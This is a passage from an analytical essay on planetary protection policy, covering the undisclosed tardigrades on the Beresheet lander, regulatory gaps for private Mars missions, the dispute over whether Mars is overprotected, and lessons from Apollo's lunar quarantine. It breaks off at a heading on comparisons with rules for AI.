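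In 2019 the FAA's rules required applicants to give a payload's name, class, size, weight, owner, orbit and planned operations, to list any hazardous or radioactive materials, and to identify the point at which the launch company would hand the payload over. They did not require information about living organisms or planetary protection.

SpaceIL applied in February 2018 and received approval in July. The space lawyer Laura Montgomery obtained the decision through a freedom-of-information request and discussed it in *No Tardigrades Here* (Ground Based Space Matters). The FAA noted that SpaceIL had placed the mission in Category II, and it planned to check "the execution of contamination control measures" before launch. The FAA therefore considered contamination, although its rules did not tell applicants to address it. But an inspector would have had little chance of noticing tiny dried tardigrades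 sealed inside an archive.

SpaceX, which held the FAA licence, was several steps removed from Arch. Arch supplied cargo to SpaceIL, and Spaceflight Industries was also a partner in the launch. Each organization relied on the others to describe their cargo truthfully.

### Was any rule broken?

Carrying the tardigrades probably did not in itself break COSPAR's guidelines. Category II required only documentation, and several thousand tardigrades weigh less than a gram, far below the 1-kilogram threshold for the organic inventory. Spivack might well have received permission if he had asked.

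Hiding the tardigrades is a more serious matter, because applicants must tell the FAA about changes to a payload, and federal law makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully conceal a material fact from the government. The Space Review argues that adding biological material to a spacecraft changes its intended use, so other agencies should have had the chance to assess it. But the FAA might have considered such a small addition trivial. SpaceIL and SpaceX did not know about the tardigrades, so they could not have wilfully hidden them. Arch did know, but it was not the applicant.

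Under the Outer Space Treaty, both the United States and Israel were responsible for the mission. The United States reviewed the payload and licensed the launch, while Israelis built and operated the lander. Israel also registered the lander with the United Nations in June 2019, two months after the crash. Neither government knew about the tardigrades, so neither properly supervised that cargo, but the treaty's duty to supervise is vague and may not require a government to uncover deliberate concealment. A breach of Article IX is less likely, because the tardigrades posed almost no threat to research.

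Spivack's announcement caused curiosity and outrage but led to little official action. A year earlier, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite radios, had acted more firmly against Swarm Technologies. Swarm had launched four small satellites on an Indian rocket after the FCC refused it a licence over fears that they would be too small to track. The company paid a $900,000 fine. Within weeks, according to The Space Review, it raised $25 million in a funding round that depended on the launch. The fine was less than 4 percent of that sum, which is a weak deterrent even though the FCC's authority was clear.

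### Did the tardigrades survive?

Spivack told the BBC that the tardigrades' chances of survival were "extremely high", as Yeager reports in *Tardigrades May Have Made it to the Moon*. In *Tardigrade Survival Limits in High-Speed Impacts*, Traspas and Burchell (2021) tested how hard an impact tardigrades could withstand. They froze two or three animals at a time in a nylon projectile and fired it from a gas gun into sand. In six shots, all the animals survived at speeds up to 728 metres per second, and none survived at 901, where the peak pressure was about 11,000 times that of the Earth's atmosphere. The survivors took longer to start moving again than 20 tardigrades that had been frozen but not fired.

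Traspas and Burchell told Science magazine that Beresheet's crash would have exceeded the lethal pressure, according to Live Science's *Tardigrades can survive being shot out of a high-speed gun*. ScienceAlert gives the lander's last recorded speeds as 946.7 metres per second horizontally and 134.3 vertically. The combined speed of about 956 metres per second is above the lethal speed in the tests, but the lander was coming in at only about 8° to the ground. Traspas and Burchell explain in their paper that vertical speed determines the peak pressure when a rock hits the Moon. By that measure, Beresheet's impact was far gentler than the shots that every animal survived.

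That calculation assumes flat ground. If the lander hit a slope or a boulder, the pressure would have been higher. The tests also used only 12 to 18 animals, and these were frozen in water, not dried and set in resin. The tests therefore do not settle whether any tardigrades survived the crash. Any that did would have stayed dormant, because the Moon has no liquid water to revive them. For this reason, *Tolerance of two anhydrobiotic tardigrades Echiniscus testudo and Milnesium inceptum* rates the risk of contamination as very low.

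### The car that crossed Mars's orbit

In February 2018 SpaceX tested its new Falcon Heavy rocket by sending a used Tesla sports car into an orbit around the Sun that crosses the orbit of Mars. According to David, the National Academies' 2018 review, as first released, said that nobody was known to have consulted about planetary protection. The corrected version, in *The Private Sector and Planetary Protection Policy Development*, says that the FAA, NASA and SpaceX did hold formal but limited consultations.

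The car was not aimed at Mars. It could hit the planet only if both reached the crossing point of their orbits at the same time, which is unlikely on any single orbit. COSPAR's limit on the chance of a launch rocket hitting Mars would have suited this kind of risk, but it was unclear whether any American agency could have made SpaceX meet it.

Officials knew about the car, so the problem there was legal authority, whereas they did not know that Beresheet was carrying tardigrades. A new licensing law could supply that authority, but it would help officials learn what a spacecraft carries only if suppliers told the truth or inspectors could catch them when they lied.

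### A duty without a regulator

Montgomery doubts that the FAA had authority to judge contamination in either case. Congress lets the FAA stop a launch that would endanger public safety, property, national security or foreign policy, but a House committee explained in 1997 that the agency had no power to regulate what a payload did after the launch phase ended. Montgomery also argues that Article IX binds only governments, and that Congress would have to pass a law to apply it to companies. She argues that NASA chose to interpret "harmful contamination" as including microbes. In her view, Congress disagrees, because it has told NASA to encourage people to live on Mars.

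Her last argument is weak, because Congress can want people to settle Mars eventually and still want scientists to look for life there first. Her point about the FAA's powers is stronger, but the agency's own rules require it to consider international obligations, which gives it some basis for asking about Article IX.

The National Academies' *Historical Context* (2018) answers such arguments by citing the duty to supervise companies under Article VI. This reading of the treaty is convincing, but the duty does not give any American agency the power to supervise them. Montgomery and the National Academies may both be right, in which case the United States has an international duty that none of its agencies has clear authority to carry out.

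The National Academies called this a "regulatory gap" and urged Congress to close it by giving a suitable agency authority over private missions that raise planetary protection issues. NASA has the scientific expertise but does not regulate companies, while the Departments of Commerce and Transportation can regulate them but lack the expertise. The National Academies suggested combining the two on the model of a 2012 agreement in which NASA and the FAA promised to share knowledge and avoid conflicting standards for carrying passengers to orbit.

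The National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations* explains that NASA can impose its rules by contract when it supports a private mission. The requirement can be looser when NASA only provides resources for someone else's mission, since the recipient then needs only to make "reasonable efforts" to follow COSPAR's policy or measures like NASA's own, as Harris (2023) notes in *Regulating Biological Contamination at the Final Frontier*. A company that uses nothing from NASA has no such obligation. Harris also finds that American environmental law does not impose one, because its reviews cover harm to the Earth but not contamination of other worlds.

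### Ten years of proposals

Successive administrations and Congresses have disagreed about which department should authorize new kinds of space activity.

| Date | Proposal | Who would authorize the activity |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | White House report to Congress | Transportation, after consulting other agencies |
| April 2018 | Bill passed by the House of Representatives | Commerce |
| November 2023 | White House legislative proposal | Commerce or Transportation, depending on the activity |
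| November 2023 | Bill approved by a House committee | Commerce |
| August 2025 | Executive order | Commerce to propose a process within 150 days |

None of the first four became law. In December 2020 the White House also published a National Strategy for Planetary Protection, which called for an updated payload review and for guidelines that considered companies' needs. The strategy addressed the right problem, but a strategy cannot give an agency new legal powers.

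The August 2025 order did not set a contamination standard either. Its main purpose was to speed up commercial spaceflight. In it, President Trump told the Commerce Secretary to propose a way of authorizing individual missions that fall under Article VI but that existing rules do not clearly cover. A private Mars landing fits that description well. A second order, in December 2025, sought more private investment and more frequent launches.

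### Who would approve a private Mars landing?

In late 2026 the FAA still appears to be the agency best placed to stop an American company's Mars lander on contamination grounds. It would have to act before launch, through the payload review, and would probably rely on NASA for scientific advice. The FCC would license the lander's radio, and another agency might have to license any camera that could photograph the Earth, but neither licence is designed to control microbes.

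The FAA has improved its payload review since Beresheet. Its newer launch rules require applicants to state what a payload is made of and whether it carries other payloads, so an honest applicant would have more reason to mention an archive containing tardigrades. But the rules do not set a spore limit for Mars. If the FAA rejected a lander for carrying too many spores, the company could argue in court that Congress had never authorized the agency to set a limit.

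The FAA's position would be stronger if the company wanted to bring Martian soil back to the United States, because the company would need a re-entry licence and a possible hazard to people on Earth clearly falls within the FAA's duty to protect public health. The gap is therefore mainly in forward contamination.

Britain and Luxembourg have laws that cover more of a mission. Britain's Outer Space Act 1986, which allows licence conditions against contamination, covers British companies' activities in space as well as their launches. Luxembourg's 2017 law on space resources requires a company to obtain written authorization for its whole mission, submit a risk assessment and accept continuing supervision. However, it applies only to missions to explore for or use resources, so it does not cover every private landing.

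Both laws specify whom a company must ask for authorization, but neither includes COSPAR's spore limits. Regulators would also have had trouble detecting the tardigrades under either law, because the accuracy of a licence application depends on what suppliers tell the company.

### Light rules or a licence

The companies' strongest argument is that most of their missions pose little risk. The National Academies agreed that nearly all current and planned private missions needed only documents and lists of organic materials. The Space Review warns that requiring decontamination for every mission to another world could add millions of dollars in costs and stifle small companies. It argues for deterring the few people who hide things rather than burdening everyone else.

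But light rules depend on trust, and concealment damages it. Foreign governments also have reason to care, since a company licensed in one country could spoil a site that scientists everywhere want to study. The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 3)* argues that the United States will find it harder to persuade others to behave responsibly if its own companies ignore accepted practice. A month before the crash, Belgium and Greece had proposed a United Nations working group on international rules for space resources.

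A licence could also give companies the predictability they ask for. Norine Noonan, a member of the National Academies' committee, told ScienceAlert that regulated businesses "want to be told this is what you have to do". Today, a company planning a Mars landing could spend years building a spacecraft without knowing how clean it must be or who will decide.

Congress could require a licence with a cleanliness standard for Mars and keep the simple paperwork for the Moon. The FAA's assumption that a payload is acceptable unless somebody raises a concern works well enough for a lunar lander, but a company going to Mars should have to show that its spacecraft is clean. The cost to the industry would be small, at least at first. In 2018 the National Academies found only two companies that experts considered serious candidates for a Mars mission, and doubted that either could fly one on its own.

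## The dispute over whether Mars is overprotected

A cleanliness standard for private Mars landers makes sense only if the existing standard is worth meeting, and some astrobiologists think it isn't. Fairén and Schulze-Makuch argued in *The overprotection of Mars* (2013) that costly sterilization was holding back the search for living Martian organisms. Catharine Conley, then NASA's planetary protection officer, and John Rummel, then chair of COSPAR's Panel, defended the rules in the next issue of the same journal.

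The argument resumed in 2017, when Fairén, Parro and colleagues called for substantially looser rules in *Searching for Life on Mars Before It Is Too Late*. Rummel and Conley answered with *Four Fallacies and an Oversight*. By 2025, Lyle Whyte, one of the four critics from 2017, was a member of COSPAR's Panel.

### Life may already have crossed

Alberto Fairén presents the main argument as a dilemma in *The overprotection of Mars?* (2013), an article about the first exchange. Spacecraft need no special cleaning if Earth life can't thrive on Mars, and if it can, it most likely already does, after four billion years of meteorites from Earth and four decades of imperfectly cleaned spacecraft.

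The second half of the dilemma depends on a suitable organism having already reached a suitable place alive. Mars might have a few damp spots where a certain cold-tolerant bacterium could grow, but meteorites might have brought only other species or landed elsewhere. Earlier landers are even weaker evidence of such an arrival. Fairén and colleagues complain that no mission has set out to explore a special region, where growth is most likely.

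Even if meteorites brought life to Mars long ago, new contamination could confuse the search for its descendants, which would be among the most interesting organisms ever found.

The meteorite argument is stronger against the rules on back contamination. Both sides cite an estimate that rocks travel from Mars to Earth about ten times as often as from Earth to Mars. Robert Zubrin, an engineer who founded the Mars Society to campaign for human settlement, has long argued that Martian rocks already land here and that a germ must evolve alongside its hosts to infect them. McLane, in *Will Mars challenge the “prime directive”?*, claims that Martian life would be too specialized to interact with life on Earth, so a sample laboratory need not protect the planet.

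The claim that a microbe must depend on a host to harm it is too strong. The bacterium that causes tetanus lives in soil and can kill people without depending on them, and a Martian microbe could also do damage by outcompeting Earth's microbes. The Martian meteorites that have landed on Earth are better evidence that returned samples would be safe, but most of those found so far spent a million years or more in space, while a sealed sample would arrive within a few years.

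Fairén and his co-authors disagree with Zubrin on this point. In *Is Searching for Martian Life a Priority for the Mars Community?*, they say the rules for returned samples should stay because nobody knows whether Martian life would be dangerous. They therefore accept precaution for material coming from Mars to Earth, even though natural exchange is more common in that direction. This is reasonable, since a mistake could harm the Earth's biosphere and not just an experiment, but it shows that they don't think natural exchange is enough reason to drop a rule.

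### Can Earth microbes grow there?

The critics have good evidence that ordinary Martian ground is hostile to life. They found only one report with any hint of growth under Martian surface conditions. In that report, bacteria from Siberian permafrost reproduced in the cold, at low pressure and without oxygen, but the researchers had given them a rich growth medium that Martian soil could not supply.

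Field studies on Earth support the same conclusion. Researchers who drove vehicles across the Arctic found that few if any microbes had spread from the vehicles to the surrounding snow. Wind constantly carries microbes into the upper Dry Valleys of Antarctica, yet the permafrost there may be too cold, dry and poor in nutrients to support active life. Mars is even colder and drier, and it gets much more radiation.

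Rummel and Conley reply that scientists keep discovering life in extreme places on Earth that resemble parts of Mars. Fairén and his co-authors correctly object that no experiment has shown growth under all Martian surface conditions at once. But few experiments have combined more than two or three of those conditions, so the lack of a positive result is only moderate evidence that growth is impossible.

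The two sides are closer on this than the titles of their papers suggest. COSPAR also calls the chance of Earth microbes proliferating on Mars "extremely low", but allows that some pockets may support growth. The remaining disagreement is mostly about those pockets. In 2021 a National Academies committee concluded that certain missions could have looser limits, partly because the Martian environment kills microbes, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Planetary Protection Rules for Mars Could be Relaxed*.

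Growth in such a pocket would probably be slow. Fairén and his co-authors use bacteria from Antarctic lake ice, which take about 2.5 years to double, as a favourable case. They say that 100 cells would need 50 years to reach about 5,000 cells per gram across a square kilometre. But 50 years allows only twenty doublings, which would produce about 105 million cells, enough for that density in 21 kilograms of soil. The correction helps their case, because the contamination would still be confined to a very small patch.

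### Spores on the wind

Wind can also spread microbes that don't grow. *Dispersal of Bacterial Spores Away From Spacecraft on the Martian Surface* (Cowing, 2026) reports a November study that modelled this risk. The researchers assumed that a landing throws 100 spores 100 metres into the air, and that every spore stays alive until a later mission collects a sample. They calculated the chance of finding one spore in a sample covering about 2 square centimetres.

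| Wind speed | Distance from the landing | Chance of finding a spore in one sample |
|---|---|---|
| None | Within 10 metres | Up to about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 metre per second | 20 metres downwind | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 metre per second | 500 metres downwind | 1 in 20 million |
| 10 metres per second | 7,000 metres downwind | At most about 1 in a billion |

A rover that drives at right angles to the wind would avoid the spores, unless vibrations from its arm shook more of them loose. The researchers concluded that the risk of a false detection was very low. They assumed that no spores die, which is cautious because sunlight would quickly kill most of those on the surface.

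The assumption about how many spores are released is less cautious. Perseverance landed with about 38,600 spores, and if all of them had blown off, the chances would be nearly 400 times higher. That would still be only about 1 in 260 at 20 metres in a light wind, but could be as high as 1 in 3 close to the lander. The study therefore makes a good case that a rover can avoid a previous lander's spores by keeping its distance. It does not cover microbes on the rover's own drill, or the molecules that dead microbes leave behind.

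### Telling a Martian from a stowaway

Fairén and his co-authors think scientists could recognize contamination by its genes. They would sequence a gene for part of the protein-making machinery that all known cells have, then compare it with a database of Earth life. A microbe carried from Earth should closely match a known species, perhaps one from the cleanroom. Martian life that shared an ancestor with Earth life should sit on a much older branch of the tree of life, and Martian life without DNA or RNA would be obviously foreign.

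Tracing a microbe to its origin has worked well on Earth. When a bacterium began killing Italian olive trees in 2013, microbiologists linked the strain to Costa Rica and concluded that it had arrived on ornamental plants.

Rummel and Conley point out that scientists are still discovering highly divergent life on Earth. The critics' own paper describes new groups that make up more than 15 percent of all known groups of bacteria. An unfamiliar sequence from Mars might therefore come from an undiscovered Earth microbe. Fairén and his co-authors accept that scientists could explain a single organism with no known relatives that way. But if the organism were Martian, those scientists would have mistaken Martian life for contamination.

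Genes are also no help when an instrument detects only organic molecules. *Mars sample return campaign*, a 2026 proposal for testing returned samples, predicts that Martian material will contain less than 10 to 40 parts per million of organic carbon. At that level, traces of lubricant or laboratory contamination could matter. Researchers can track these with control samples, which makes contamination more manageable, but cleanliness is still necessary.

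A commentator in Smithsonian Magazine who disputes some of the 2021 committee's findings still agrees that contamination would make Martian life harder to identify and should be avoided. A false detection of life could also hurt those who want fewer rules. COSPAR warns that it might keep a sample in containment and lead to needlessly strict requirements for every later mission.

### What the rules cost

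Fairén says that Viking spent more than 10 percent of its $1 billion budget on planetary protection, but he gives no breakdown. In Scientific American's *Is NASA Too Worried about Contaminating Mars?*, he also predicted that protection could "easily double" the cost of a life-seeking mission.

The shares reported for Curiosity and Europe's Rosalind Franklin rover are much lower, at no more than about 5 percent, but neither rover is clean enough to enter a special region. Rummel and Conley say that experience with real missions shows that cleaning is not a great obstacle. Fairén and his colleagues respond by citing an earlier paper in which Rummel himself warned that reducing microbes on landers "could be unnecessarily expensive", depending on a mission's goals. They also cite a report that most spacecraft designers thought making modern electronics survive Viking's heat treatment would be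 extraordinarily expensive. Nobody has baked a whole Mars lander since Viking, so the real cost today is unknown.

A better cost estimate would not settle the dispute, because both sides treat cost as secondary. Fairén says that if the risk were real, agencies would have to sterilize "whatever the cost", but that even $1 million is too much for something unnecessary. Conley and Rummel say the expense is a problem only if the objectives aren't worth it.

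### The best places to look

Fairén and his co-authors complain that the Rosalind Franklin rover is not allowed to search the parts of Mars where life is most likely to be. They want rovers as clean as Curiosity to have immediate access to special regions, including salty seeps and shallow ice.

The rover's scientists see less of a problem. *Habitability on Early Mars and the Search for Biosignatures* explains that the mission mainly looks for signs of ancient life, so its planners chose an ordinary site and focused on keeping the sampling equipment sterile.

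Rummel and Conley question whether special regions are the best places to look for life. They say nobody has confirmed one on Mars, and the best candidates, such as deep aquifers, are beyond the reach of current missions. The critics ask what the rules are protecting, in that case. One answer is that a precaution can make sense before anyone confirms the danger. But this precaution can also create a deadlock, because only a very clean rover may visit a possible wet site, and no agency is likely to pay for one until somebody shows the site is wet.

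The two sides also disagree about why so few missions have looked for living organisms since Viking. Fairén blames the rules in part, while Rummel and Conley say Mars scientists have not been convinced that such a mission is a high priority. Beagle 2 carried life-detection instruments in 2003, so the rules didn't make these missions impossible, but they may have made them less attractive than a geology mission with an easier standard to meet.

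### The Stern board

In 2019 NASA asked a board led by the planetary scientist Alan Stern how to improve and streamline its planetary protection rules. Four of the board's 11 members came from SpaceX, Blue Origin, Lockheed Martin and the Commercial Spaceflight Federation, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Takes Step Towards Modernizing Planetary Protection Guidelines*. These organizations had an interest in lighter rules, but the other members included scientists with no obvious commercial stake.

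NASA (2019) published the board's unanimous report after about three months of work. The board wanted NASA to reassess its guidelines at least twice a decade, settle requirements early in a project, and tell engineers what to achieve without prescribing how. It also recommended working out which parts of Mars belonged in Category IV and which could move to Category II, which has much lighter requirements. But it still called contamination planning "essential" for missions to places of high astrobiological potential.

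The National Academies' *Assessment of the Report of NASA's Planetary Protection Independent Review Board* (2020) agreed with much of this but found that the board gave no explanation for many of its conclusions. It also disputed the board's claim that there were "more appropriate" ways to show compliance with the Outer Space Treaty than following COSPAR's guidelines. Stern said the board had meant the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, but that committee leaves the guidelines to COSPAR.

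The board's idea of treating different parts of Mars differently is a moderate version of the critics' position. It fits the evidence better than relaxing the rules everywhere, because scientists know much more about dry plains than about possible wet spots. The later reforms of 2026 would similarly let a Mars mission's requirements depend more on where it lands.

### People cannot be baked

Neither side has a way to apply a spore limit to astronauts. Fairén and his co-authors estimate that a human body contains roughly 70 trillion human and bacterial cells. Microbes on a robot begin to die after launch, and nothing replaces them. A crewed spacecraft has to provide warmth, water and air for years, which also keeps the crew's microbes alive.

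Some of these microbes will escape through airlocks, spacesuits, leaks and waste. Mining ice for water or fuel could bring them to the places where they are most likely to grow. NASA Watch's *NASA’s Planetary Protection Review Addresses Changing Reality of Space Exploration* reports that NASA's then-administrator Jim Bridenstine said in October 2019 that microbes outside a suit would live only for seconds. That was too optimistic, because microbes in the shade can last much longer.

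COSPAR accepts that a crew can't do everything inside closed systems, but says that the goals of planetary protection "should not be relaxed" for human missions. The methods can differ. It sets no microbial limit for crews, since nobody could specify everything they would carry, and asks instead for these precautions:

- Robots should examine any uncharacterized site before astronauts enter it.
- The mission should monitor the crew's microbes, and one crew member should be responsible for planetary protection.
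- The crew should treat pristine samples from uncharacterized sites or special regions as a restricted Earth return.
- The mission should be able to quarantine the crew, both during the trip and afterwards.
- The first missions should follow cautious rules, which later missions should relax only after scientific review and consensus.

These precautions can limit and document contamination, but they can't keep Mars as clean as a robotic mission could. COSPAR's promise not to relax its goals is therefore realistic only if the goal is to keep evidence of Martian life recognizable.

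The precautions are also far from ready to use. *An airlock concept to reduce contamination risks* noted in 2023 that nobody had worked out the detailed procedures or built the hardware a crewed mission would need to meet strict cleanliness requirements. NASA's July 2020 interim directive on crewed Mars missions treated some contamination as unavoidable and called for research before the agency settled on detailed requirements. NASA later cancelled the directive, and the procedures the agency adopted in 2021 cover only robotic missions.

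Protecting Earth could be even harder because a crew, unlike a suspect sample, can't be abandoned in space. Rummel and Conley warn that exposure to Martian organisms could affect whether astronauts get permission to come home. An unknown Earth microbe left by an earlier robotic mission could raise the same concern, so cleaning robotic spacecraft now may also help future crews.

### Does a crew make cleaning robots pointless?

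Fairén asked in 2013 whether all these procedures were "valid just for the next two decades", until the first astronaut arrived. Even if they were, they would give scientists two decades to look for life in clean conditions. Astronauts would also land in one place first, and the rest of Mars might stay clean for much longer.

The critics' own evidence suggests that Earth microbes hardly spread across Arctic snow and die quickly on Mars. If so, a human base should contaminate mainly its surroundings. Fairén and his co-authors reply that a base, unlike a robot, would keep producing living microbes. That makes a base much dirtier than a robot, but it doesn't show that microbes could colonize distant places.

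Their case for urgency is stronger, since evidence near a landing site will be easier to interpret before people arrive. In 2017 they called for 10 to 20 years of thorough biological exploration, with robots that could sequence genes on Mars. Rummel and Conley also want to know, before astronauts are sent, whether they are likely to encounter Martian organisms. The two sides agree that robots should search first but disagree about how clean the robots must be.

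An international working group is now deciding what robots should do before people land. Cowing (2026), in *Preliminary Findings of the Mars Science Scope*, reports that the group is identifying research that human arrival could affect and measurements that would protect crews or the Earth. The group plans to rank these by scientific value, urgency and usefulness for exploration, and scheduled a public briefing for 18 November 2026. Ranking by urgency would be useful because a search for microbes beside a future base must happen before astronauts arrive, while some studies of Martian rock can wait for them.

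### Do the rules protect too little?

Other critics want to protect Mars for reasons besides science. *Putting the ethics into planetary protection* (Cooper, 2018) describes three scientists who want planetary protection to address the ethics of contaminating inhabited worlds. The Stern board likewise noted that neither NASA's nor COSPAR's rules directly addressed the ethics of threatening alien life.

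In *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?*, Likavčan (2025) compares several arguments for wider protection. Michael Mautner values life itself, while Woodruff Sullivan would protect even lifeless planets and moons. Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck propose parks on Mars to protect landscapes, historic sites and places for future study. Likavčan rejects the idea of an untouchable wilderness and treats conservation as one of several responsible ways to shape the Solar System.

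Parks on Mars could be a workable compromise, because they would allow development elsewhere. In *The Future of Space Activities and Preservation on Mars*, Profitiliotis and Haqq-Misra (2023) surveyed a panel of experts over three rounds in 2021 and found support for protecting several kinds of value. But they aimed to recruit only about 20 people, all from Western organizations, so the survey is weak evidence of what people worldwide would accept.

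The largest omission from the current rules is terraforming, which means making Mars more like Earth. COSPAR's policy does not explicitly address deliberately changing a whole planet's climate. Koeppel, Roelofs and colleagues (2026), in *What We Could Lose Trying to Make Mars Habitable*, cite recent studies suggesting that metallic nanoparticles in the atmosphere could warm Mars by at least 30°C within a century.

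Science could lose a great deal if Mars were warmed. Layers of ice and dust near the Martian poles may record up to 30 million years of climate history, and buried ice elsewhere may extend the record by 470 million years. No mission has taken a core from either. Koeppel and colleagues warn that warming would melt or evaporate the ice and alter minerals that have stayed dry for billions of years. They want COSPAR to draft a policy on such changes and space agencies to study the ice first. Scientists began discussing a clearer definition of "harmful contamination" for Mars at COSPAR's assembly in August 2026.

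Terraforming is much further off than the next rover landing, so COSPAR had good reason to deal with microbes first. But anyone who wants to keep Mars clean for science should also object to warming it before scientists have studied the ice. This argument for wider protection doesn't depend on rocks or microbes having rights.

### Facts and values

Several of these disputes are about facts. Experiments could show whether any Earth microbe grows under all Martian conditions at once, and robots could check a suspected wet spot for water. Engineers could estimate the cost of a modern lander clean enough to enter such a spot. Fairén has said that a real risk would justify any cost, which suggests that good evidence of growth could change his mind.

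Scientists who agreed on the facts could still disagree about how much risk to accept. If a dirty rover had a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating a wet site and a 1 in 10 chance of finding life there, one scientist might send it at once and another might wait ten years for a cleaner one. Their choice would depend on how they weigh an earlier discovery against permanent damage, and on how soon they expect astronauts to arrive.

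People could still disagree about the value of Mars apart from science even if the planet were proved lifeless. Such proof would remove most of the reason for limiting spores, along with Mautner's concern for Martian life. But Sullivan would still want to leave the planet alone, while a settler might think a lifeless planet is exactly the right place to bring life.

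## What the cases share, and how far they apply to rules for AI

Nearly every planetary protection rule came about because somebody was planning a mission or had found signs of water, and none followed a known case of harm.

| Rule | What prompted it | Who wrote it | Measure | Cost | Who checked | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterile planetary landers (1964) | Sputnik and plans for probes | COSPAR, after American scientists pressed for limits | 1 in 10,000 chance of an organism aboard | Unknown | The launching country | A switch to limits on contamination, then to categories in 1984 |
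| Lunar quarantine (1969) | Plans to land astronauts | NASA, with a committee from several agencies | 21 days' isolation and tests on samples | $8.1 million to build the laboratory | The committee | Clean results from three landings |
| Viking's baking (1975) | First American landers on Mars | NASA, under COSPAR's overall cap | 1 in 10,000 chance of contamination per spacecraft | Disputed; by one account over 10% of $1 billion | NASA | Viking's own soil results |
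| Spore limits for Mars (1994) | Plans for new landers | COSPAR, on American advice | 300,000 spores on surfaces | Under 0.4% of Curiosity's budget | Space agencies | Possibly risk models, proposed in 2026 |
| Special regions on Mars (2002) | Signs of water and ice | COSPAR | 30 spores on hardware that enters | Unknown | Space agencies | Reports of growth in colder conditions, and a wider safety margin |
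| Lunar inventories (2008) | Evidence of polar ice | COSPAR | A list of organic materials | Mostly paperwork; amount disputed | The operator | Artemis and studies of exhaust |
| Icy worlds (2026) | Evidence of more oceans | COSPAR | 1 in 10,000 chance of a living organism reaching a warm enough place | Unknown | Space agencies | Too new to have changed |

The rules usually tightened after discoveries, as with the Martian gullies and the Moon's polar ice, and often loosened when a space programme needed them to, as with Ranger in 1963 and the Moon in 2021. The main exception is Viking, whose soil results gave scientists a good reason to stop baking ordinary landers. The 2026 proposals for Mars came about both because scientists know more about the planet and because NASA's administrator wants to explore it faster.

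Rules also accumulate. In NASA's *Restructured COSPAR Planetary Protection Policy Recently Released* (2024), the agency's planetary protection officer, Nick Benardini, says that earlier updates "simply added to the existing policy". His description fits most of the changes, but not the one in 1984, when COSPAR replaced its probability cap with categories.

A reader of Ray's study of the lunar quarantine asked whether institutions ever stop guarding against a catastrophic risk once they have taken it seriously. NASA did, ending the quarantine after less than two years of crewed landings. The rules against carrying Earth life to other worlds have lasted much longer, partly because no single result could show that they were unnecessary.

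### When operators followed the rules

Operators complied most willingly when a rule protected something they wanted. Viking's managers baked their landers, even though a lower estimate of microbial growth would have excused them from doing so, because stray microbes could have ruined their own experiment. When a rule threatened a mission, NASA usually set it aside. It stopped sterilizing Ranger, opened the Apollo capsule at sea, and moved Curiosity to a less strict category after engineers had opened its box of drill bits. Galileo and Cassini fit this pattern less well, since NASA destroyed both to protect moons that neither spacecraft would study again, but by then both had nearly finished their work.

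The people who wrote the rules often gained from them. Biologists wanted uncontaminated planets to study and money for the research. Horowitz was an exception, a biologist who argued for less sterilization even though he had an instrument to protect. The health and agriculture officials who pressed for the lunar quarantine had no experiments on the Moon, but they did have legal powers at the border.

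Those powers mattered more than the strength of the evidence. In 1959, according to Ray, hardly anyone worried about lunar germs, but by 1966 guarding against them had become a condition of the Moon landing. That March, members of a House subcommittee, including Donald Rumsfeld, objected to paying for another NASA building in Texas, and the first budget left it out. NASA spent two weeks reviewing 27 existing facilities. The closest match was the Army's biological weapons centre at Fort Detrick, which could not take the samples without disrupting its other work. The House then approved the money by 349 votes to 10.

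The laboratory cost about 0.03 percent of the roughly $24 billion that NASA spent on Apollo up to 1969. Staff, equipment and the recovery operation added to that, but the price of the building was clearly not why NASA's containment of any lunar microbes fell short. Containment was weakest where improving it would have endangered the crew or delayed the landing.

Apollo was also unusual in having outside reviewers with real authority. They found the weakness in the recovery plan but accepted it two months before launch, when refusing would have meant postponing the Moon landing. Outside reviewers are much less useful if they get their first realistic chance to refuse that late.

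### Lessons that others have drawn from Apollo

The philosopher Toby Ord discusses the lunar quarantine in *The Precipice*, a book about risks that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. A book review on the Bayesian Investor blog lists the quarantine among Ord's examples of experts being careless about tiny chances of catastrophe. Another is the first atomic bomb test in 1945, before which scientists had calculated whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere.

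Richard Fisher compares the decisions about the bomb test and Apollo in *The moments that could have accidentally ended humanity*. Ord objects that no disinterested party reviewed the calculation for the bomb test, and that there is no evidence any elected representative knew about the risk. Apollo had an outside committee and a debate in Congress, and its containment still leaked. Review and democratic oversight may be necessary for handling such risks, but they were not enough for Apollo.

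Fisher is unfair to officials in writing that they opened the hatch for the astronauts' comfort. Ray reports that NASA's engineers had calculated in 1966 that the air inside the capsule could become dangerously hot without venting, and that no ship's crane could safely lift it with the crew aboard.

A rough calculation shows why Ord still objects. Suppose that keeping the hatch shut carried a 1 in 100 chance of killing all three astronauts, or 0.03 expected deaths. About 3.6 billion people were alive in 1969, so opening the hatch would have been the worse choice if it added more than about a 1 in 120 billion chance of killing everyone. This makes a strong case for caution if one takes such small probabilities seriously, but the result then depends on a guess about the twelfth decimal place, and nobody could have estimated the danger from lunar microbes that precisely.

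The law professor Jonathan Wiener uses the hatch to illustrate a wider problem, which he named in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). He argues that people mismanage very rare catastrophes for three reasons. They have no memory of such an event to alarm them, their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of possible deaths, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter someone whose mistake would also destroy the courts. According to History News Network's *Science Historian*, the historian Dagomar Degroot similarly sees Apollo as an example of the tendency of scientific projects to neglect unlikely existential risks in favour of smaller, likelier ones.

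Apollo supports Wiener's first reason only in part, because officials built a laboratory to guard against a danger nobody had ever seen. It probably helped that the danger resembled familiar ones, such as smallpox in the Americas and invasive plants. Memory seems to have mattered more in decisions about the hatch, since the engineers could remember Gus Grissom nearly drowning but had no experience of a lunar plague.

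Wiener and the lawyer Chase Hamilton have since proposed new international institutions for risks that cross between planets. According to *The Future of Interplanetary Risk Regulation* in The Regulatory Review, they argue that the treaty's key terms are vague and that COSPAR depends on national regulators, some of them too new to enforce much. They want regular updates as scientists learn more, without stifling useful missions. Ord's recommendations at the end of *The Precipice*, by contrast, include none on back contamination, as *Thoughts on Toby Ord's policy & research recommendations* points out.

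### Few direct comparisons with AI

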